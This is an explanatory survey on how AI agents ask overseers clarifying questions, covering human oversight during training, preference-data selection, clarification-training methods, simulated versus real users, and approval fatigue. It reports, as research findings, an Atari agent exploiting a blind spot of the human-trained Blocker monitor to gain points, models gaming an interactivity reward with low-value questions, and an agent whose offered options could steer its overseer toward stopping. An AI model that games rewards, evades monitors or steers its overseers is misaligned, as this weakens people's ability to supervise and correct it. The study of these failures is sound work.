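The agent has to make the finished work follow every answer the overseer gives. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant that keeps the answers separate and visible for this purpose. It asks yes-or-no questions about small design decisions, such as whether authors may see who reviewed their papers. It shows five questions at a time, because more overwhelmed people in early trials. The programmer can add a comment, change an earlier answer or add a decision it did not ask about.

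The assistant lists each decision and writes tests for it. In a study, 14 programmers understood the finished code more accurately when they used the assistant than when they used an ordinary planning agent. Kasibatla and colleagues also concluded that programmers need ways to reconcile and revise their decisions later in development.

Tests for individual decisions can catch an agent that forgets an answer, but they can miss a conflict between two answers. In the shop, a test that the agent erased the inactive customers and a test that it kept the unpaid invoices would both pass. To catch the mistake before the real deletion, the agent would have to run the job on a copy of the database and check that every unpaid invoice still shows who owes the money.

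## Asking during training and training a model to ask

The shop's agent asks its manager about one job. A model can also ask people for information during training, and their answers then affect how it behaves in every later job. This is different from training a model to ask its users questions. A model can collect thousands of people's judgements during training and still never ask a user anything, because the judgements taught it what people like and not when to ask. By contrast, most methods for teaching a model to ask its users questions rely on simulated users, so no person has to answer anything during training.

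### Asking people while the model learns

Human-in-the-loop training repeats a cycle in which the model attempts some tasks, the system selects attempts for a person to review, the person responds, and the training procedure updates the model.

In Christiano's essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward for only some of its attempts. Either the system reveals rewards at random, or the agent requests them and must limit its requests. In the second case, the agent decides when to ask, as with a query, but receives only a score, as with a label request. Suppose the shop's agent practises on 1,000 copies of the customer database and the manager has time to score 20 of the results. The agent would learn slowly if it ignored the other 980 attempts, so the challenge is to learn from those too, for example by working out how the database behaves and which results the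 manager would probably have scored highly.

A score that arrives after the attempt is too late if the attempt does serious harm. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues therefore had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games and block any "catastrophic" action before it happened. In Pong, for instance, they defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The person replaced each blocked action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The system recorded all the person's decisions and used them to train a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person and take over after about 4.5 hours.

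Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the character can die in more varied ways, the death rate fell from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames.

The human time $C$ depends on three numbers:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

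Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous places, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

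One remedy they propose is to call the person only when the agent approaches a situation it has not met before. This could save most of the person's time, but the system must recognise every new kind of danger, and it will not call anyone about a danger it misses.

### Which comparisons to collect

With language models, people usually compare responses instead of blocking actions. *CoAct* (2026) describes the active learning cycle for such comparisons, in which the current model writes several responses to each instruction and a selection rule picks the pairs for a person to judge. *CoAct* also trains on comparisons labelled by an AI.

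The training step is often direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It uses the same formula for preferences as a reward model does, but calculates each response's score from the language model itself:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model now gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave before this training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other one.

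Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared ways of choosing the pairs. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote responses. A group of small networks predicted how good each response was, and the disagreement between them indicated how uncertain the prediction was. A selection rule then picked two responses to compare. The table shows how much a model improved after training on the resulting comparisons, in points out of 100:

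| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Gain for a language model | Gain for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that are probably the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest gap in quality that seems plausible | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always one small and one large model from the same family | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

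Training a language model on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the best selection rules improved it more than training it on 60,000 chosen at random. If each comparison took a person one minute, the smaller sets would cut the work from 1,000 hours to 167 or less. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full set, which is only a third fewer.

Active learning usually means asking about whatever is most uncertain, but for language models this did worse than random selection. Two strong responses may be hard to rank, so the label tells the system something new about preferences, but the pair is a poor example to learn from. A good response paired with a bad one is a clearer example, even though the label is easy to predict. The method in the last row of the table uses no judgments, because it always treats the larger model's response as better. Much of the saving therefore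 seems to come from finding good teaching examples rather than from asking people more informative questions. A language model supplied all the labels in this experiment, so the saving in human time is an extrapolation.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no saving when training four models with up to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The selection rule picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in quality. It gave no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The rule did help to stabilise the smallest Gemma model during training for harmlessness. Some runs with random selection badly damaged that model's general abilities, with an average loss of 10 to 12 points on standard benchmarks for two of the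 judges, and the rule avoided almost all of this damage.

The candidate responses probably explain much of the disagreement. Thirty models of very different ability produce pairs with large gaps in quality, but Oh and colleagues used responses written by the model in training, which are likely to be more alike. Neither experiment tested both kinds of candidate. The selection rule may matter too. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that many existing methods borrow their selection criteria from classical experimental design, which does not account for how preference data works. Their own methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data. Depending on the setting, choosing which comparisons to label could save a developer five-sixths of the labels or none.

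### Where to keep an answer

Suppose the manager has told the agent that "inactive" means customers with closed accounts. The answer can stay in the conversation, go into a written specification that the agent reads before each job, or become part of the model's weights, another name for its parameters:

| Where the answer is | Where it applies | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | This job | The manager sends another message |
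| A written specification | Every job for which the model reads the document | Someone edits the document |
| The model's weights | Every user of the model | Developers change the training data and train the model again |

An answer given in the conversation is the easiest to correct, but the agent will have to ask again next month unless someone saves it. A written specification avoids this, and the manager can read it to check what the agent will assume. If developers also used the specification to train the model, as Anthropic does with its constitution, editing it is less effective because the old version has already influenced the weights.

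Answers trained into a model's weights apply most widely and are the hardest to inspect. They can also fade as training continues. Saunders and colleagues heavily penalized an agent for catastrophes in Pong but no longer blocked it from causing them, and it never stopped. Even in an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of a forbidden action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers stopped the learning and made the agent always take its most probable action, it attempted no more catastrophes, which suggests that it had been forgetting and relearning how to avoid them.

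Keeping the answers in a separate network worked better. The Blocker protected other agents without further training, including one that had previously learned to seek out catastrophes. It was also fairly easy to correct. An early version for Road Runner worked for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to earn extra points by dying in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by 95%. This was quick because the Blocker was small and the researchers could look through its training data. Finding what taught a large language model to interpret "inactive" in a particular way would be much harder.

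In any case, the developer should not train the manager's definition into the weights, because other companies use the word differently. The developer can usefully teach every copy of the model to notice that the word needs defining and to ask for the definition instead.

### Why a guess gets the better rating

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect, like Laidlaw and colleagues, that models guess instead of asking because people rate one response at a time, before they can see how a clarifying question would affect the rest of the conversation.

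Suppose ten managers each ask an agent to remove inactive customers. Seven mean customers with no purchase in 12 months, and three mean closed accounts. The agent can propose a complete plan based on purchases or ask what "inactive" means. The managers rate the plan 9 out of 10 if it fits their meaning and 3 if it doesn't. They rate the question 5, because it is sensible but completes none of the task. The plan averages $0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 3 = 7.2$, so training on these ratings teaches the agent to guess.

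Now suppose the managers answer the question and see the resulting plan before giving a rating. All ten get the right plan and rate it 8, one point lower because of the extra exchange. Asking now earns an average rating of 8, compared with 7.2 for guessing.

How the developer combines the ratings also matters. In a simple vote, the guess would still win seven to three, because the seven managers whose meaning the agent guessed correctly would rather not have been asked. Zhang, Knox and Choi avoid this by counting how many people end up with the answer they wanted, which in this example is ten for the question and seven for the guess.

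### Giving a question credit for what follows

Their experiments used factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several correct answers depending on what the person meant. The researchers simulated one user for each possible answer. A model wrote six clarifying questions, the simulated users replied, and another model used each reply to give an answer. The researchers ranked the clarifying questions by the share of users who got the answer they wanted, then used DPO to train the model that wrote them on these rankings. When they let the model choose between asking and answering, they included a direct answer in the ranking and favoured it in a tie, so a clarifying question had to satisfy more users to rank above it.

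The table shows how well the models' answers matched what the users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, learned from examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions rated by themselves | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions rated by the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
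| Chooses whether to ask, rated by the later answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Rating a question by the answer it made possible raised scores by four to six points more than rating the question by itself. But the models that chose whether to ask did so in 56% to 61% of cases and gained only three or four points over direct answers, compared with about 12 for models that always asked. Questions also improved the results when nothing was ambiguous. This may be partly because the simulated user knew the right answer. The researchers removed replies that contained it, but a reply can still give a hint.

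*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) uses a different measure of a good result. It pairs 110 descriptions of imaginary people with 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, in 25,500 combinations. GPT-4 receives both the description and the request, then writes an ideal response. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, is given only the request and has up to three turns to question a simulated person who matches the description.

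For each training combination, Mistral had ten such conversations. The system kept the one that made the ideal response most probable:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \ln p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

Here $g$ is the ideal response, $t$ is the request, $s$ is a conversation, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability under the original model. In the shop, the ideal response might be a plan to archive customers with closed accounts. A conversation that established what "inactive" means would make this plan much more probable than a conversation about the company's history would. The model then trained on the questions in the best conversations, and the process repeated.

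After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final responses to the original model's in 72% of cases. With two other models playing the person, the best figures were 65% and 62%. The training also had to include final responses, because a model trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking, and its results got worse with each round. Training on GPT-4's ideal responses failed too, because they contained personal details that had never come up in the conversation, and the model learned to invent such details.

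Better questions may account for only a small part of the 72%. In one test, the original model wrote all the final responses, using either the trained model's conversations or its own. GPT-4 preferred the responses based on the trained model's conversations only 57% of the time after two rounds of training, and 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the original model had not learned to use the answers to the questions, so much of the gain probably came from learning to use them.

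Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a response for the whole conversation it leads to, much as AssistanceZero learned from later moves in its building game. The reward for a response $m_j$ is the average score of the conversations that could follow:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens}, 1) + \text{interactivity}\right]$$

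The system estimates this average by having GPT-4o-mini play the user for a few more turns. The second term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A language model scores the interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response provides code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not ask for. Another response asks about such choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code because it looked more complete. The whole-conversation reward was higher for the response that asked questions, most clearly when the simulation ran two or three turns ahead.

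Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions:

| Measure | Original model | Instructed to ask | Trained with whole-conversation rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a document to the target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
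| Interactivity when writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity rose much more than document quality. The reward includes interactivity directly, so a model can earn some reward by asking questions that seem engaging but contribute little.

*CollabLLM* also provides the best evidence from real users. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and spent 10.4% less time. They rated the document 9 or higher in 56.9% of cases, compared with 39.3% for the original. Some liked being asked about things they had not considered, although one complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. People who used the instructed model also complained about repeated questions, and they took longer than those who used the trained model. Good questions can therefore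 save people time, even though each takes time to answer.

### Training the choice between asking and answering

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) directly train a model to choose when to ask a question, which rewarding good questions does not teach by itself. They start with conversations in which each turn has a known right action, either to ask or to answer. The preferred response is the one from the conversation. Gemini writes the rejected response, which is a direct answer if the right action is to ask and an unnecessary question if the right action is to answer.

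During training, the model also writes its own response to each turn, and the system updates the pair:

1. If the model chose the wrong action, its response becomes the rejected one.
2. If it chose the right action, the system simulates the rest of the conversation.
3. If the final answer is good enough, the simulated conversation becomes the preferred one. Otherwise it becomes the rejected one.
4. The model trains on the updated pair with DPO.

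For example, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, and the table listed \$909 for 2019 and \$1,305 for 2018. A model that learned only from example conversations answered \$909. The model trained on contrasting pairs asked which year the user meant, learned that it was 2018, and gave the right figure.

The experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters and between 50 and 250 training conversations. Each task has its own scale for the quality of the final answer:

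| Task | Conversations | Choice of action, examples only | Choice of action, contrasting pairs | Final answer, examples only | Final answer, contrasting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial tables | 50 | 69.0 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| Questions about financial tables | 250 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| Questions about a text | 50 | 44.6 | 52.3 | 64.2 | 68.8 |
| Questions about a text | 250 | 45.1 | 53.3 | 59.8 | 75.1 |
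| Database commands | 50 | 77.4 | 80.8 | 21.9 | 43.6 |
| Database commands | 250 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 51.0 | 52.3 |

For the first two tasks, the choice between asking and answering is scored by averaging the F1 scores for the two actions, so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common one. For database commands, the score is the percentage of correct choices. Contrasting pairs helped much more with 50 conversations than with 250 on database commands, but on questions about a text, they improved the final answers more with 250 (by 15.3 points, compared with 4.6 with 50).

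The contrasting pairs seem to teach the model when to ask, and the simulated conversations seem to teach it how to use the reply. Without the simulated conversations, the model trained on 50 financial conversations chose between asking and answering almost as well (81.4 compared with 82.2), but its final answers after asking were worse (50.1 compared with 57.2).

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to ordinary requests in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models they tested asked about fewer than 11% of these. They then built a benchmark, VagueBench, from complete requests. Each request has two vaguer versions, one that obscures what the user wants done and one that also removes details. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" might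 become "Help me work on this article". A simulated user reveals a missing fact only if the model asks about it.

Their training method, DialogGRPO, prepares the conversations in advance. A strong model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions at each point, and a simulated user answers them. The result is a map of possible conversations, and routes that recover the same facts meet at the same point. Each question $q$ then gets a reward:

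$$R(q) = Q(q) + \alpha \min(n_q, n_{\max})$$

Here $n_q$ is the number of new facts the question recovers, capped at $n_{\max}$, and $\alpha$ sets how much each one counts. $Q(q)$ is the average score of the conversations that continue from the question. Each conversation's score is how well its final answer would cover the user's needs, minus a penalty for each turn.

Suppose a user has asked for help with an article, and the model can either ask whether to summarise or translate it, or ask how long the result should be. Each question recovers one fact, which earns 0.1. But knowing that the user wants a summary makes the next questions easier to choose, so the conversations that follow the first question score 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 after the question about length. Adding the two parts gives rewards of 0.8 and 0.6. The method compares each question with the alternatives at the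 same point, so the first is one standard deviation above the average and the second is one below. If training weights each question by $e$ raised to its number of standard deviations from the average, the first counts about seven times as much as the second.

After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on 88.4% of the requests with an unclear aim and 91.2% of the vaguest ones, up from about 2%. On the vaguest requests, its final answers also matched the users' needs much better, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.38. The untrained models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked for clarification on at most 11% of the vaguest requests. Newer models may ask more often.

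### The habit of asking and the judgement of when to ask

A model could learn from all this training that questions earn rewards, without learning when a question is needed. It would then ask more often about everything. To distinguish a habit from judgement, researchers have to measure how often the model asks when nothing is missing:

| Model | Test | Asks when it should | Asks when it should not |
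|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Questions about a text | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| The same, trained with *CollabLLM* | Questions about a text | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | VagueBench | 1.6% to 2.0% | 1.6% |
| The same, instructed to ask | VagueBench | 38.4% to 47.2% | 42.8% |
| The same, trained on the best conversations | VagueBench | 82.0% to 85.6% | 6.4% |
| The same, trained with DialogGRPO | VagueBench | 88.4% to 91.2% | 5.2% |

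When Qwen was only instructed to ask, it asked about complete requests about as often as vague ones. *CollabLLM* did better, but its accuracy on unambiguous questions fell from 90.4% to 72.3%, so the rate of unnecessary questions almost tripled. Wu and colleagues still describe this accuracy as high. Only about 12% of the questions in this benchmark seem to be ambiguous, judging by the scores that both *CollabLLM* and *Learning to Clarify* report for it. At that rate, about four in five of the trained model's questions would be unnecessary. However, the model had trained on programming tasks and had never seen this kind of question.

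The VagueBench results are the strongest evidence that training can teach a model to judge when to ask. The model learned to ask about nearly all vague requests and almost no complete ones. Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute this restraint to the way DialogGRPO compares alternative questions. But the version that only imitated the best conversations was almost as restrained, so the restraint probably comes mostly from the training examples, which both versions shared. The same process also removed information from the training and test requests, so the model may have learned partly to recognise the results of that process.

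The Qwen model's results on other data are less convincing. On a set of factual questions it had not trained on, it asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1%, and its F1 score for choosing when to ask was 26.3. These figures imply that about two-thirds of its requests concerned ambiguous questions. In the version of the benchmark that Zhang, Knox and Choi used, 60% of the questions were ambiguous, so requests made at random would have been nearly as well targeted.

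Zhang, Knox and Choi's own model has a similar weakness. With Llama 2, its decisions to ask or answer agreed with people's labels of what was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. It did better on a measure that also accounts for whether the model knows the answer, scoring 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random decisions. The model may have learned to ask when it would otherwise get the answer wrong. That is useful, but a model can be unsure because it lacks knowledge that the user may not be able to supply.

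In *Learning to Clarify*, the results depend on the task. The model's choices about whether to ask were good for financial tables. For questions about a text, they scored 53.3 at best, while a model that never asked would score about 47. For database commands, they were nearly perfect, but a model that had only imitated 250 conversations did just as well. The researchers made the ambiguous database requests by altering clear ones, which may have left signs that are easy to learn.

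The training data has to include cases where the model should not ask. The HiL-Bench training had none, while the training on requirement trees penalised questions that got a "don't care" reply.

A model that recognised every missing fact would still need to judge which ones are worth asking about. VagueBench, like HiL-Bench, gives equal credit for every fact. Zhang, Bao and colleagues note that the reward settings determine how often the model asks, and recommend adjusting them for each application. But a single setting can't make the shop's agent ask about unpaid invoices and also decide for itself how to sort a list. The agent's training would need to include jobs where a fact is missing but any reasonable choice is acceptable, and reward the agent for going ahead without asking.

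## How far the overseer's answers can be relied on

A model that asks only about what matters still depends on the overseer's reply. Most experiments assume that the overseer knows the answer, gives it when asked, and is available when the model needs it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, for example, a simulated user answers the agent's question with the text that the researchers removed from the task. The shop's manager, by contrast, might not have decided what "inactive" means before the agent asks, might write "No, not those" without saying which customers to remove, or might be on a flight when the question arrives.

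### People leave out facts that they have

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, examined how people release facts they hold, and whether agents ask for the ones that matter. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The agent has the company's records, but some are out of date. An operator, who plays the overseer, has notes with the changes. For example, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 according to the notes, but by 11:40 according to the records.

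The agent can ask questions, use optimisation software to work out a plan, and revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent gets no facts by asking "Any other constraints?" but gets the new return time by asking "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?"

The software also lets the researchers calculate how much each missing fact matters. A plan has a loss of 1 if it breaks a constraint that really applies, which makes it infeasible. For a feasible plan, the loss is the gap between its result and the best possible result, as a share of the best result and up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a missing fact $h$ is the smallest loss that the agent can guarantee without knowing whether $h$ is true:

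$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x; \theta),\ \ell(x; \theta_h)\}$$

Here $x$ is a plan, $\ell$ is its loss, $\theta$ is the problem without the fact and $\theta_h$ is the problem with it. This measure uses the worst case and needs no probabilities, unlike the value of information. If the same plan is best with and without the fact, the regret is zero. In a sweet-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from \$3,250 to \$2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so an agent loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe and has a regret of 0.093.

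Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. The new return time for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, and 0.007 for one that knows all the other changes.

The tasks include look-alikes, which resemble the important facts but have zero regret. For example, Vehicle 2 also has a new return time, but the same plan is best with or without it. An agent that asks about everything will learn both return times, while one that considers how each answer could change its plan should favour asking about the return time that matters.

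Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks, with a simulated operator that they had calibrated against people. The table shows results for each model's first plan, before any feedback:

| Model | Infeasible plans | Average loss | Average loss with all facts | Important facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
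| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the loss came from missing information rather than an inability to plan. The three models that asked regularly learned important facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than look-alikes. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the look-alikes. Each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

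Feedback hid much of this weakness. After up to two revisions, those three models had average losses between 0.42 and 0.45, although their first plans had differed much more. GLM-5.3 Flash asked less than one question per task, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. An agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong even if it never asked, so a benchmark that scores only the final result can make poor questions look adequate.

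To find out how people answer, the researchers had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An uncalibrated simulated operator, a language model given the notes and the rules for answering, left out that fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans.

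Ignorance probably doesn't explain this, because the participants, though not experts, had the notes in front of them and could see a check of each plan. The rule about specific questions may have made them hold back, but it can't account for the difference alone, since the simulated operator had the same rule. The app also stopped participants from pasting text, which may have encouraged short replies.

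### Simulated overseers compared with people

Tang and colleagues used these sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which writes each reply in three steps:

1. A program picks the type of reply at random, using the rates at which people accepted plans, rejected them, hinted or stated a correction. It also sets a length and a maximum number of facts.
2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message literally asks about.
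3. The language model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

The calibrated operator was closer to people in how it replied, but not on every measure of how well the agent did:

| Measure | People | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting fact left out after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Final plans that were optimal | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
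| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

The differences in the last two rows are within the margin of error. The comparison of replies included people whose sessions the researchers had used to build the operator, so it may make the calibrated version look better than it is. About 1% of that version's answers were wrong or invented.

DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible more often with the uncalibrated operator (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9% of sessions), but its final plan was infeasible slightly less often (6.1% compared with 7.6%), so the uncalibrated operator did not simply make the tasks easier. The main finding held with either simulation. On 24 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible 14 times with the uncalibrated operator and 16 times with the calibrated one, but once or twice when the operator supplied all the facts at the start.

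A larger study found that simulated users usually do make an agent look better. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer service agent. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems with people. It solved more with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

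The simulated customers volunteered more information and complained less than real people did. A person might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated customer gives a full name, email address, order number and date, which leaves the agent nothing to ask. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Telling one model to behave more like the people in the study improved some features of its replies but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

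The choice of simulated user also affects scores. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users gave agents scores that were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

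Benchmarks with simulated overseers can therefore show large effects, such as the harm from missing facts, but their scores don't predict how often an agent will succeed with people. Differences of a few points between agents could disappear or reverse. Most of the training methods have the same limitation, since a model trained with an overseer who always supplies the fact gets little practice at following up on "No, not those". Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulations for broad comparisons, then testing with people on a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

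### Answers that form in response to the question

In Ask2Decide, each operator had the answer in writing, but a real manager who mentions "inactive customers" may never have decided what that means. Such a manager chooses a definition while replying, and the question can influence the choice.

The preferences people report can depend on how they are asked. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people a bet with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. Similarly, an overseer could rank two plans differently when a model asks for a comparison than when it asks for a score for each.

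An overseer's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they said the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they said 400 people would die under that same programme, only 22% chose it. In the shop, the overseer may say yes more quickly to "Should I clear out the dead accounts?" than to "Should I permanently erase 4,210 customer records?"

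An earlier question can also change the answer to a later one. In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether their country should admit communist reporters. A little over a third said yes, but nearly three-quarters did when the interviewers asked beforehand whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. These studies concern gambles and public policy, so the effects may be smaller for a manager who knows the business well.

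Some questions are beyond the overseer's expertise, and people often answer such questions anyway. Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewers first asked whether they had one. A manager who doesn't know how the database links invoices to customers might likewise pick one of two technical options an agent offers, just to get on with the job.

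The options an AI model offers with a question can steer the overseer's answer. *Ask, Don't Equip (2026)* analyses a project in which a coding agent and a person sped up programs for graphics chips. The agent asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them offered an option to accept the current state or stop. Yet every large improvement came after the person questioned a limit the agent had claimed or pointed it to a different part of the system. A less persistent overseer could have chosen one of those options and missed the improvements.

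If the manager misremembers the shop's definition of "inactive", the agent can correct the mistake by checking the company handbook or asking again. If two definitions start out equally likely and the manager is right 90% of the time, two matching answers would raise the agent's confidence to about 99%, provided the errors are independent. But if the question's wording would have produced the same reply whatever the manager wanted, a second matching answer adds no evidence.

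Asking again in different words can show whether an answer depends on how the question was phrased. If the manager agrees to "clear out" the accounts but refuses to "erase" them, the agent has not yet established what the manager wants. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of reliability, because people may remember what they said and try to stick to it. An answer can also become outdated without having been a mistake, because the manager can learn something from the agent's first results and sincerely change the request.

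### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next), and experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent work without approving each action, which suggests they were watching for problems instead of checking every step.

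Later data from a different group of users reverses the comparison. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from public software projects up to September 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns.

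Baumann and colleagues note that they found a much lower rate of asking than Anthropic did. The users differ, since *SWE-chat* covers only open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions. The studies may also count questions differently. *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification uses Claude Code's question tool, and if the researchers counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions asked in ordinary text.

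Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems*, found that people took 3% to 27% longer to complete a task and made twice as many errors when they were interrupted during it rather than between tasks. The shop's agent should therefore try to send its questions together, so that the manager can deal with them between other jobs.

*SWE-Clar (2026)* suggests that this need not harm the work. Coding agents either asked all their questions after reading the project materials and before writing code, or could continue asking while they wrote it. With one model, 30 tasks passed only when the questions came first, and seven passed only when questions could continue. With another, the numbers were 29 and three. The agents seem to have had trouble fitting later answers into code they had already written. Agents still have to ask late when a question only becomes apparent during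 the work, especially if a wrong guess would destroy something.

### Approving without reading

People who are often asked for permission can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Like the earlier figure of 93%, this rate alone does not show that users were careless.

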